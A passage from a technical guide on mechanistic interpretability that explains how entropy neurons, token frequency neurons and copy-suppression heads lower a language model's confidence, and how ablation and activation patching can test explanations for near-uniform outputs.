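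l_X − l_Y = [((x − mean(x)) ⊙ γ) · (u_X − u_Y) + n (w ⊙ γ) · (u_X − u_Y)] / σ(x + n w) + β · (u_X − u_Y)

For an entropy neuron, the second term in the square brackets is close to zero. If w is also perpendicular to the rest of the stream, the divisor follows from Pythagoras' theorem, where d is the width of the stream:

σ(x + n w)² = σ(x)² + n² |w|² / d

In the invented example below, the stream has a length of 60 before the neuron activates. X has a logit of 18, Y has 15, and the other 50,255 tokens in a GPT-2-sized vocabulary all have 0. The example omits the learned bias β.

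| Length the neuron adds | Length of the stream afterwards | Log-odds of X against Y | Shares of X and Y | Candidate mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.0 | 95%, 5% | 0.999 |
| 25 | 65 | 2.8 | 94%, 6% | 0.997 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.8 | 86%, 14% | 0.53 |
| 144 | 156 | 1.2 | 76%, 24% | 0.03 |

When the candidates' combined probability has fallen to 3%, X still has three quarters of it. To bring the log-odds down to 0.1, the neuron would have to add a vector about 1,800 long, thirty times the length of the rest of the residual stream.

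If the stream already has a component along w, σ² gains an extra term, 2n(x · w)/d. This term is negative when the component points in the opposite direction to w, and the neuron can then shorten the stream and make the output sharper.

The model adds the bias β after the division, so as the stream grows, the logits approach β W_U instead of zero. In GPT-2 these logits correlate with token frequency, so common tokens would remain more likely than rare ones even with a very large entropy-neuron output. Models that use RMSNorm without a bias would approach a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

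### Finding the neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that raising the activation of these neurons had an unusually large effect on the entropy of the output, and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues later worked out the mechanism.

They measured two things for each neuron in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. One was the length of its output vector. The other was how unevenly that vector would affect the logits:

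LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · w) / (|u_t| |w|)

A LogitVar near zero means the neuron pushes all the logits by about the same amount, which hardly changes the probabilities. A few neurons had very low LogitVar but long output vectors. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors should have shrunk if they did nothing useful. Stolfo and colleagues took their length as a sign that the neurons affect the output indirectly.

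Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at about index 755, which leaves roughly a dozen directions with almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the effective null space of the unembedding, and all six of the entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively into it.

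Surprisingly, training leaves such directions unused, though the model could have used them to distinguish between tokens. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may contribute. Two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in dropout, and the one trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the last ten or so. This compares only one pair of models, and it doesn't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

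### Total and direct effects

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. This is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the calculation with σ held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

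1 − direct effect / total effect

The total and direct effects differed a lot for the six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect. The more of a neuron's output vector lay in the effective null space, the larger the share of its effect that passed through the normalisation.

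The study also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. An entropy neuron in a Pythia model may therefore do more than rescale the logits.

In a different test, described in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced σ with a fixed number at every normalisation step in GPT-2. They did this one step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each change. With a fixed divisor, lengthening the stream can't shrink the logits, so entropy neurons should have no effect. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons are inactive in the altered models.

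The altered models were only slightly worse at predicting text. On a filtered test set, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. This suggests that GPT-2 can do without most of what the normalisation contributes, although fine-tuning may have created substitutes. On unfiltered data, the altered GPT-2 XL failed badly on a very small number of sequences, which raised its mean loss to 130 nats, against 2.4 for the original. The medians were almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute the failures to extreme overconfidence, the kind of error that entropy neurons would reduce.

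### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues studied the neurons by giving GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. In the second half, induction heads can predict nearly every token by copying, so the model becomes confident. Four of the six entropy neurons also changed their activation substantially.

The researchers then clipped individual neurons during the second half by lowering any activation above the neuron's first-half average to that average. Clipping neuron 2378 in the last layer, written 11.2378, reduced output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident than it would have been with its copying heads alone. On ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, clipping it reduced entropy by up to 20%.

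The 70% reduction in entropy is small in absolute terms because the outputs were already confident, so their entropy was low to begin with. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the log-odds between them are 4.0. The more likely token then has a probability of 98%, and the entropy is 0.090 nats. Raising the log-odds to 5.5 lowers the entropy to 0.026 nats, a fall of about 70%. In this example, the neuron had been dividing the logits by less than 1.4. The same division would reduce log-odds of 3 to about 2.2, lowering the more likely token's probability from 95% to 90%.

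Lower confidence can reduce the average loss because confident mistakes add so much to it. If copying is right 98% of the time and the model gives it log-odds of 6, the average loss is 0.122 nats. With log-odds of 4, the loss on correct predictions rises from 0.002 to 0.018, but the loss on wrong ones falls from 6.0 to 4.0, and the average drops to 0.098. Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off on web text, where neuron 11.2378 slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and reduced the largest losses on confident errors. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

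Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, activates strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is least reliable. If a text contains "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr.", the next word may be "Smith" or a new name, so some uncertainty is appropriate.

Entropy neurons respond to activity in earlier layers. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, the average activation of neuron 11.2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation stayed near 8. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating. If an entropy neuron is unusually active on a flat output, the next step is to find out what activated it.

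### Why direct logit attribution misses the effect

Direct logit attribution holds σ, the scale in the final normalization layer, fixed, so it misses an entropy neuron's main effect, which is to change σ. The neuron adds almost nothing along u_X − u_Y, the difference between the unembedding vectors of tokens X and Y. The method therefore assigns it a contribution near zero on every prompt, even when it is lowering the model's confidence.

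The approximation can also be inaccurate for ordinary components. Baroni and colleagues compared the attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect in GPT-2 Small and zero in the model with fixed divisors.

These errors apply to the logit of a single token. For two nearly tied candidates, the method is more reliable than you would expect from the 49% figure, because changing σ only multiplies the difference between their logits. If the log-odds are 0.1, even a 30% change in σ moves them by about 0.03. The attribution still adds up to the right small number, but it can't show whether all the contributions were small because a large σ had shrunk them, which can be checked by recording σ separately.

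### Entropy neurons in larger and tuned models

In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They selected neurons that had low LogitVar and whose output vectors lay mostly in the effective null space. They didn't require the vectors to be long, because in Llama-3-8B the neurons that met the other two conditions had shorter vectors than most.

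Tighidet and colleagues used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer can follow the prompt ("Italy"), follow the training data ("France") or do neither. The researchers set the entropy neurons to their average activation and counted how often the type of answer changed. They then compared this with the effect of doing the same to 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

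| Model | Width of the residual stream | Directions in the effective null space | Answers that changed type | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 40 | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 48 | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 48 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 96 | 0.5% | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 96 | 0.5% | 99 |

The null space of GPT-2 Small has 40 directions here but only about a dozen in the earlier study. The singular values fall off steeply, but the cutoff for including a direction is partly a judgement.

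Many of the changes were towards copying the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had followed neither source switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. This fits the idea that entropy neurons restrain copying, but the overall numbers are tiny, and for Mistral and Pythia they are not clearly different from chance.

The measure is also poorly suited to the mechanism, because the models always gave their most probable token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which token that is. In Llama and Mistral, whose final normalisation has no bias, every changed answer must come from the small direct effect that these neurons still have on the logits. The study therefore shows that larger models contain neurons with the right weights and that these neurons affect some tokens' logits slightly more than others, but it doesn't measure how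 much they flatten the output.

Instruction-tuned models give much more concentrated probabilities than base models when asked for a random choice. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and concluded that these neurons don't account for the difference in confidence. The same neuron can still activate differently in the two versions on a particular prompt, so an analyst comparing a flat base output with a sharp tuned one should also record the activations.

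### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which change the logits in proportion to how common each token is. If f_t is the frequency of token t in the training text, such a neuron changes the logits by roughly

α (log f_t − average of log f over the vocabulary)

The number α depends on the neuron's activation and can be positive or negative. The effect on two candidates is

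change in (l_X − l_Y) = α log(f_X / f_Y)

If X and Y are equally common, the neuron doesn't change their log-odds, so an existing preference for X survives even if the output as a whole moves closer to the unigram distribution. If they differ in frequency, the neuron can happen to make them equally likely. For example, suppose the log-odds favour X by 1.6 and Y is five times as common as X. With α equal to 1, the neuron subtracts log 5, which is also about 1.6, so the two candidates become about equally likely.

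The researchers tested the neurons in Pythia 410M by setting each one to its average activation and then restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction. If a neuron works by changing that component, restoring it should cancel most of the effect on the loss, and it did for a small group of neurons. Removing these neurons also changed the distance between the model's output and the unigram distribution, in some cases as much as removing an entropy neuron did. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons changed this distance much more than the frequency neurons did.

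One of the neurons, 23.417, moves the output closer to the unigram distribution by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This works because the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. The neuron increased entropy on ordinary text but decreased it on repeated passages, where clipping the neuron made entropy rise. An analyst therefore can't infer from the neuron's weights alone whether it will raise or lower confidence.

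### A direction for uncertainty

In January 2026, an experiment found a related structure in a model about the size of GPT-2, whose unembedding had no bias that could store the token frequencies. During the first 600 training steps, three of the 768 residual-stream dimensions came to store them instead. When one of these, dimension 275, was strongly negative and the others were zero, the output was roughly the unigram distribution.

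A mixture of the three dimensions, with about half the weight on dimension 275 and a quarter on each of the others, matched the frequencies almost perfectly. Its loss against them was 7.73 nats, compared with a best possible loss of 7.66 and 10.8 for a uniform guess. The experimenter called this mixture an uncertainty vector. One of the three dimensions favours tokens that begin a document, and another favours tokens that continue a word.

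Dimension 275 acquired its role by chance. The starting vector for " the", which makes up 3.4% of the training text, had a very negative value in that dimension. The first updates made the unembedding associate negative values there with tokens that often follow " the", which tend to be common. The MLPs then learned to push the dimension negative for nearly all inputs, which strengthened the association. Another random start might have favoured other dimensions.

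The uncertainty vector and an entropy neuron both make the rest of the stream relatively smaller. The difference is that the unembedding responds strongly to the uncertainty vector. After normalisation, the stream always has about the same length, so a larger component in one direction leaves less room for everything else. If a fraction r of the squared length lies along the uncertainty vector, and the rest of the stream alone would give log-odds of a, then roughly

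l_X − l_Y = √(1 − r) · a + √r · log(f_X / f_Y)

For two equally common names, the second term is zero. If a is 3, the log-odds are 1.5 when r is 0.75 and 0.3 when r is 0.99. As r approaches 1, the two names' probabilities approach equality because their frequencies are equal.

As with any fallback to token frequencies, the output becomes flat only over candidates that are about equally common, and even then their total probability should be low. If two candidate names each make up one in ten thousand tokens, a model that has fallen back completely gives them a combined probability of 0.02%.

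The evidence for this vector comes from one small model early in its training, and such a vector is less necessary in models with an output bias. The general idea that a few directions can represent token frequencies is better supported, because Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that use such a direction in several trained models.

### Attention heads that suppress a leading candidate

Some attention heads lower confidence in one specific token. *Copy Suppression* describes one such head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7). When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the prompt, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

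The weights support this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most, and for 96%, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this behaviour, what remained accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's output across ordinary web text.

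Most heads in GPT-2 Small reduce the entropy of the output, but L10H7 and a few similar heads increase it. L10H7 also makes the model less overconfident. The researchers don't know whether such heads develop because they improve calibration or because they correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers.

Suppression can produce a near-tie that an entropy neuron can't. In the earlier example, X has a logit of 18 and Y has 15. Suppose both appear in the prompt, and a suppressing head with a copying strength of −4 gives 0.8 of its attention to X and 0.1 to Y. The head lowers X's logit by 3.2 and Y's by 0.4, so the log-odds fall from 3 to 0.2 and the candidates' combined probability is split 55% to 45%. Together they still hold 99% of the total probability, because the head changed only their logits. Direct logit attribution would clearly show the head's contribution of −2.8 to the difference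 between the two logits.

No measurement shows such a head causing a tie on its own. On sentences with two names, L10H7 and a second head reduce the correct name's lead, but not by enough to change the model's top prediction. Suppression can also sharpen an output when it acts on the weaker candidate. For example, a head that lowers the repeated name in these sentences increases the correct name's lead.

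*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied how this second kind of suppression develops in Pythia models during training. Early on, the models favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. When Pythia 160M performed worst, the head that later suppresses this name gave its repeated mention less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. Both the attention and the effect grew as the model improved. Two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford went through the same sequence. A model that moves from favouring the wrong name to favouring the right one must pass through a stage where it favours them equally on average. In an early checkpoint, a flat output may therefore mean that suppression has developed just far enough to cancel the copying.

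Suppressing heads exist in other models, including GPT-2 Medium, but are weaker in the Pythia models that *Copy Suppression* examined. They act only on tokens that appear in the prompt, so they can't explain a tie between two words that aren't in it.

### Calibration across the layers

These components all act near the end of the model, where confidence can change with little effect on accuracy. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured accuracy and calibration error at each layer. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error rose until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell over the last few layers, while accuracy barely changed. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed similar trends.

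This pattern could explain why a candidate leads clearly at layer 28 but only slightly at the end. The drop in confidence may be an improvement. If a model answers a group of four-option questions at chance level, it should be about 25% confident in its answers, so the flat output would be better calibrated than a confident reading at layer 28. However, the results are averages over many questions, so a lower calibration error doesn't show that any single output became flat.

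Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the unembedding's null space was responsible. They removed the directions with the smallest singular values, up to 15% of the total, from the unembedding. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration error rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. This is little evidence for or against entropy neurons, because the entropy-neuron account also predicts a small effect. The removed directions already had almost no effect on the logits, and the final normalisation comes before the unembedding, so a long vector in the null space still increases σ after the edit.

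Averaging the directions in which the last three layers changed the residual stream, then adding the result to the stream, reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects, but one computed from Phi-2 didn't work for Mistral or Llama-2. The average direction was not confined to the null space, so the correction probably involves more than entropy neurons. Part of the improvement may still come through the normalisation, because adding almost any vector to the stream can change σ.

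The way the final answer's probability changes from layer to layer may not show whether a model is uncertain. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to track this probability in five models on 12 datasets, and the curves for certain and uncertain outputs were largely aligned. It is therefore worth checking whether similar prompts show the same late fall in confidence before treating it as the cause of a flat output.

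### How much flattening these components can explain

Entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence somewhat, but their measured effects are far too small to turn a 95–5 preference into a near tie. When the candidates are already close, these neurons can bring them closer to a tie. For example, dividing log-odds of 0.5 by 1.4 gives 0.36, which moves the split from 62–38 to 59–41.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for a particular prompt. Apart from the fixed contribution of β, the log-odds are inversely proportional to σ, so an analyst can compare σ at the last layer with its value on similar prompts that the model answers confidently:

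log-odds at the usual σ = measured log-odds × (measured σ / usual σ)

If a flat output has log-odds of 0.1 and σ is 40% higher than usual, the log-odds would have been 0.14 at the usual σ, and the output would still have been flat. σ would have to be thirty times its usual value to reduce log-odds of 3 to 0.1. If σ is normal, entropy neurons can't be the main cause, however active they are.

A suppressing head or a token frequency neuron subtracts from the log-odds instead of dividing them. Like any cancelling contribution, it can explain a flat output only if it subtracts clearly more on that prompt than on similar prompts where the model stays confident.

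## Testing an explanation by changing the model's activations

Lens readings and attention maps record a run without altering it, so they can show only that two things occur together. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish these observations, which show what a model represents, from interventions, which show what it uses. If an attention head divides its weight evenly among four answer letters and the output is flat, the attention map looks the same whether that head caused the tie or an earlier head failed to pass on the answer. An analyst has to change a component's activity and run the rest of the model on the result to tell these cases apart.

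### Ablating a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

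Zero ablation also tends to disturb the final normalisation most. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated a late head in Pythia 160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct logit, the normalisation divisor shrank in all cases after zero ablation, in 98.75% after mean ablation and in 90.66% after resample ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because nothing else came after the head. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adds that breaking a model by pushing it into a state no text produces does not show which components matter.

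Flat outputs have a further problem, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make easy to calculate. They paired true statements with false ones that differ in a single attribute. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner, with midpoint m. Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

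A dose of 1 leaves the run unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement the model is reading, and −1 swaps it. Suppose a component's activation is 8 in this run and 2 with the other statement. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −1.7, slightly more than a full swap. If the activations are 5.1 and 4.9, the dose is −50. Mean ablation with a dataset average of 5.5 gives doses of 0.17 for the first pair and 5 for the second. A component that fails to distinguish the candidates will often have activations as close as the second pair, so a standard ablation can change its activation far more than switching statements does. For a four-option question, a safer replacement is the component's average activation over four matched prompts, one for each correct letter. This removes the preference for a letter but keeps the information about the format.

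Near-uniform probabilities are also easy to shift. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds turns 50–50 into 60–40 but turns 99–1 only into 99.3–0.7. Ablating almost any head will therefore visibly change a near-uniform output, and it will often change which candidate leads. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with the ablation of random components of matched size. For a single head, an analyst might ablate 100 random heads from nearby layers and count the original head's effect as meaningful only if it is larger than the effects of nearly all the random heads.

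### Patching from a prompt with a sharp answer

Activation patching needs three runs. The analyst runs a source prompt and saves its activations, runs the target prompt normally, and then runs the target again with one of its activations replaced by the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising when the model works properly on the source prompt and fails on the target, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. They call the reverse noising, which tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

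To denoise a flat output, the analyst copies in activations from a similar prompt that has a sharp answer. This is usually more convincing than patching in the other direction, because many kinds of damage make a sharp output flatter. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such damage can even look like an improvement. If the model starts out confident in the wrong answer, a patch that pushes it towards uniform raises the right answer's log-odds. It is harder to sharpen a flat output by accident, and an accidental change wouldn't match the source prompt's answer each time. If the analyst patches from four prompts with the answers A, B, C and D, the output should change to the matching letter each time. A patch that produced one of these letters at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all four.

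A patch that leaves the output flat is weaker evidence, because the choice may depend on signals from two heads. If both signals are missing, restoring either one alone does nothing. Noising would find both heads, since removing either signal from the sharp run breaks the answer. If either head is enough on its own, denoising finds both but noising misses them. Patching two suspected heads together is therefore worthwhile before ruling them out.

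A successful patch may also fail to locate the cause precisely, because an activation in a late layer already contains the effects of everything before it. For example, copying the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer always reproduces the source's answer. Finding the earliest layer at which the patch works narrows the search. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and then using path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another.

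The source prompt should contain the same candidates in the same places, or the patched head may simply copy the source's names. It should otherwise differ as little as possible. One can also apply the patch gradually. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) blends the activations of two runs:

h_patched = h_target + α (h_source − h_target)

If the activation carries the preference, the log-odds should move steadily towards the source's answer as α rises from 0 to 1. A sudden jump suggests that the patch has pushed a later component into a different state.

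### Forcing an attention pattern

An analyst can also replace a head's attention weights while leaving its value vectors unchanged. The new weights may come from a sharp prompt or from the explanation under test, such as 0.9 on X and 0.1 on Y. For a head with a copying strength of 10, these weights should produce log-odds of 8 in favor of X. If the log-odds moved toward X but reached only 0.3, that would show that the even attention did not keep the candidates equally likely.

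Increasing the attention weight on one token reduces the weight on others, and that reduction might itself affect the output. The control is to move the same amount of weight onto an irrelevant token. Researchers have also forced attention patterns to find what a later component responds to. When Stolfo and colleagues made an induction head attend to the first token, an entropy neuron's activation fell.

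### Freezing the final normalisation

Ablating any component can change σ, the divisor in the final normalisation, and with it every logit. Holding σ at its original value during an ablation removes this side effect, and Rushing and Nanda suggest it as a way to keep an ablated model closer to its normal state. They also derive the size of the effect for a head in the last layer that nothing else reads. For two candidates, with S and S′ as the divisors before and after the ablation, it is

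change in (l_X − l_Y) = (S/S′ − 1)(l_X − l_Y) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution)

The first term is nearly zero when two candidates are tied. But if S/S′ is 1.02, a candidate that leads an ordinary word by 10 logits extends its lead by 0.2 logits. The candidates' total probability can therefore change while how it is split among them hardly changes.

Setting σ to its usual value instead tests whether a large σ caused the tie in the first place.

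### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected results for the main causes of a flat output that should have favoured one candidate.

| Cause | Ablate the component | Patch from a sharp prompt | Force attention | Set σ to its usual value | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head copies the candidates evenly | Their logits and the candidate mass fall, and the shares stay even | The source's query makes the head select the source's answer | All the weight on X puts X ahead | Still tied | The mass survives ablation, or X doesn't lead when it has all the weight |
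| Attention to the decisive token is too thin | Almost no change | The head's output from a short prompt separates the candidates | More weight on the decisive token separates them | Still tied | The tie survives the extra weight |
| Late layers raise all the candidates without choosing | Removing an MLP that raises them lowers the mass and leaves the shares even | The stream from just before the choice produces the source's answer | Turning the selecting heads to one label puts it ahead | Still tied | The tie survives the patched stream |
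| A late component flattens an existing preference | The earlier lead returns | The component's output from the sharp run brings the lead back | Turning a suppressing head away from the leader brings the lead back | The lead returns only if a large σ caused the tie | The lead returns under none of these |

Ablation is a poor test for thin attention. Removing a head that adds only 0.1 to the log-odds changes the output about as little as removing an irrelevant head. Ablating the same head on the short prompt is more informative, because the head should be important there.

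Copying the candidates equally and failing to choose between them often occur together, because both can result from a missing signal about which candidate is right. They differ in what raises the candidates' probability, which can be tested by removing the copying head. If their total probability collapses, the head was raising it, and if it stays high, MLPs or other heads were. In either case, a patch that breaks the tie shows that the later layers could have chosen, and the next component to investigate is the earlier one that should have supplied the signal.

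For late flattening, ablating the component should raise the log-odds by roughly the amount its direct contribution lowered them. If direct logit attribution assigns a suppressing head a contribution of −2.8, ablating that head should raise the log-odds by about 2.8, unless other components change their outputs in response. A change of 0.4 would leave most of the flattening unexplained.

### Measures that work when the baseline is flat

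Researchers usually report a patching result as the fraction of a difference that the patch restores:

score = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target)

Here m is a measure such as the log-odds. With a sharp source at 4.0 and a flat target at 0.1, the denominator is 3.9 and the score is meaningful. But an analyst may also want to compare two versions of a question that both give flat outputs, with log-odds of 0.1 and −0.1. The denominator is then only 0.2 in size, and a random change of 0.3 in the right direction scores 150%. Barez and colleagues warn that this denominator can approach zero, and mention a newer version of the score that stays between 0 and 1. Bounding the score makes averages less erratic, but a comparison of two tiny numbers is still imprecise.

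The necessity score can also exaggerate trivial changes. It is 1 minus the ratio of the measure after ablation to the measure before. An ablation that moves log-odds only from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a score of −2.

One common remedy is to drop prompt pairs with small denominators. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this in one test, keeping 229 of 256 pairs. In a study of flat outputs, this filter could remove the cases that need explaining. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead divides the average gain by the average denominator, and checks that the average denominator stays positive across randomly redrawn sets of prompts. If three pairs have gains of 2, 2 and 0.5 and denominators of 4, 4 and 0.1, the average of the three ratios is 2.0, mostly because of the last pair, while the ratio of the averages is 0.56. For a single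 flat prompt, the change in logits is clearer than either of these measures.

The log-odds alone don't show which candidate's logit changed. If X and Y both start at 14, raising X to 16 or lowering Y to 12 gives the same log-odds and the same shares, but the first change raises the candidate mass and the second lowers it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports differences in probability as well as in logits, because other tokens can gain probability without changing a logit difference. With more than two candidates, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of the alternatives from the logit of the original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) likewise compares the correct option with the average over all the options, since a component may support the correct option by lowering the others. Comparing with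 an average can still miss a tie. If four options have logits of 16, 16, 12 and 12, the first leads the average of the others by 2.7 but ties with the second.

A sensible minimum is to record each candidate's logit, the candidate mass and the normalised entropy before and after every intervention. The logits are easiest to compare after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Entropy alone is not enough because it changes little when the candidates are nearly tied.

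Log-odds of zero can also be the sum of large contributions that cancel. Suppose one head adds 4 and another adds −4, and neither head's output depends on the other's. Removing the positive head gives −4, removing the negative head gives 4, and removing both gives 0. An analyst who only removed both together would conclude that neither mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that consistently make the right answer less likely as an unsolved problem for judging whether a set of components is complete, because a set that omits them can perform better than the whole model.

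### Compensation after an ablation

Other components often respond to an ablation in a way that makes up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct contribution

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation has been observed in several model families on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Ablation can therefore make an important head look irrelevant, so an explanation that names the head may seem to fail.

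Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, account for the repair exactly. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in sentences with two people and measured the right name's lead over the repeated one:

loss at the output = lost contribution − relaxed suppression − backup − normalisation

When the researchers removed the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from relaxed suppression, meaning that suppressing heads lowered the right name's logit less than before. Another 0.51 came from backup, the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and the remaining 0.14 came from the normalisation.

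They then prevented the responses by holding selected backup heads and the suppressing heads at the outputs they had before the ablation.

| Model | Contribution removed | Lead lost, responses allowed | Lead lost, responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, removing heads that supplied 0.80 logits slightly increased the correct name's lead. Judged by ordinary ablation alone, these heads would have seemed to do nothing useful. The larger models compensated for much less of the loss, so an ablation result from a small model may not hold for a large one. These figures come from one type of templated sentence.

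Estimates of how much of the compensation comes from the normalisation differ widely. Rushing and Nanda found that the normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They advise treating this as a rough indication, because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% and used only the tokens where the head contributed most. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to the normalisation, and in GPT-2 XL this part never exceeded 0.21 logits. The estimates probably differ partly because Rushing and Nanda followed the logit of a single correct token, whereas the other two studies compared competing answers. Rescaling changes a difference between two answers less than it changes a large logit. The lower estimates are the better guide to the shares in a flat output.

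Ahmad and colleagues also dispute the idea that components react to damage. They argue that the compensating parts oppose the ablated one all along, in proportion to its signal, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. In their true–false task, a component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ λ

A negative γ marks a counterweight, a direction that opposes the ablated component's signal. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the values at two further doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. For this task, the straight lines are good evidence against Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is too noisy to have one simple explanation. But the researchers chose directions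 that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and these directions may not represent compensation in general.

When a tie arises because a later component cancels an earlier one, the order of the ablation tests matters. Suppose an early head adds 4 to the log-odds and a later component subtracts whatever the head added. Ablating the head removes both contributions and leaves the tie in place, which makes the head look irrelevant. Ablating the later component reveals a lead of 4. Testing the later component first, or holding its output fixed while ablating the head, avoids this mistake.

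Backup heads require joint tests for a similar reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of ablating each alone. This ranking scored only 0.60 at separating eight known backup heads from the rest, where chance is 0.50. Ranking the heads by how much this effect grew once the main heads were also ablated raised the score to 0.94.

### A complete diagnosis on invented numbers

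The numbers in this example are invented. A 32-layer model reads a 30,000-token travel guide that mentions once that a museum closes on Thursdays. The model must then choose the closing day from A (Monday), B (Tuesday), C (Thursday) and D (Sunday). It gives the four letters probability shares of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24.

The candidate mass is 0.97, so the model is correctly predicting a letter as the answer. However, it spreads the probability almost evenly among the letters, with a normalised entropy of 0.999 and a largest log-odds between any two letters of 0.12. Changing "Thursdays" in the guide to another listed day changes no letter's share by more than 0.02. When the guide is cut to 300 tokens, the model gives C a share of 0.97, and the same changes switch its answer to the correct letter every time. The near-uniform output for the full guide is therefore wrong, and the model can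 use the fact when the text is short.

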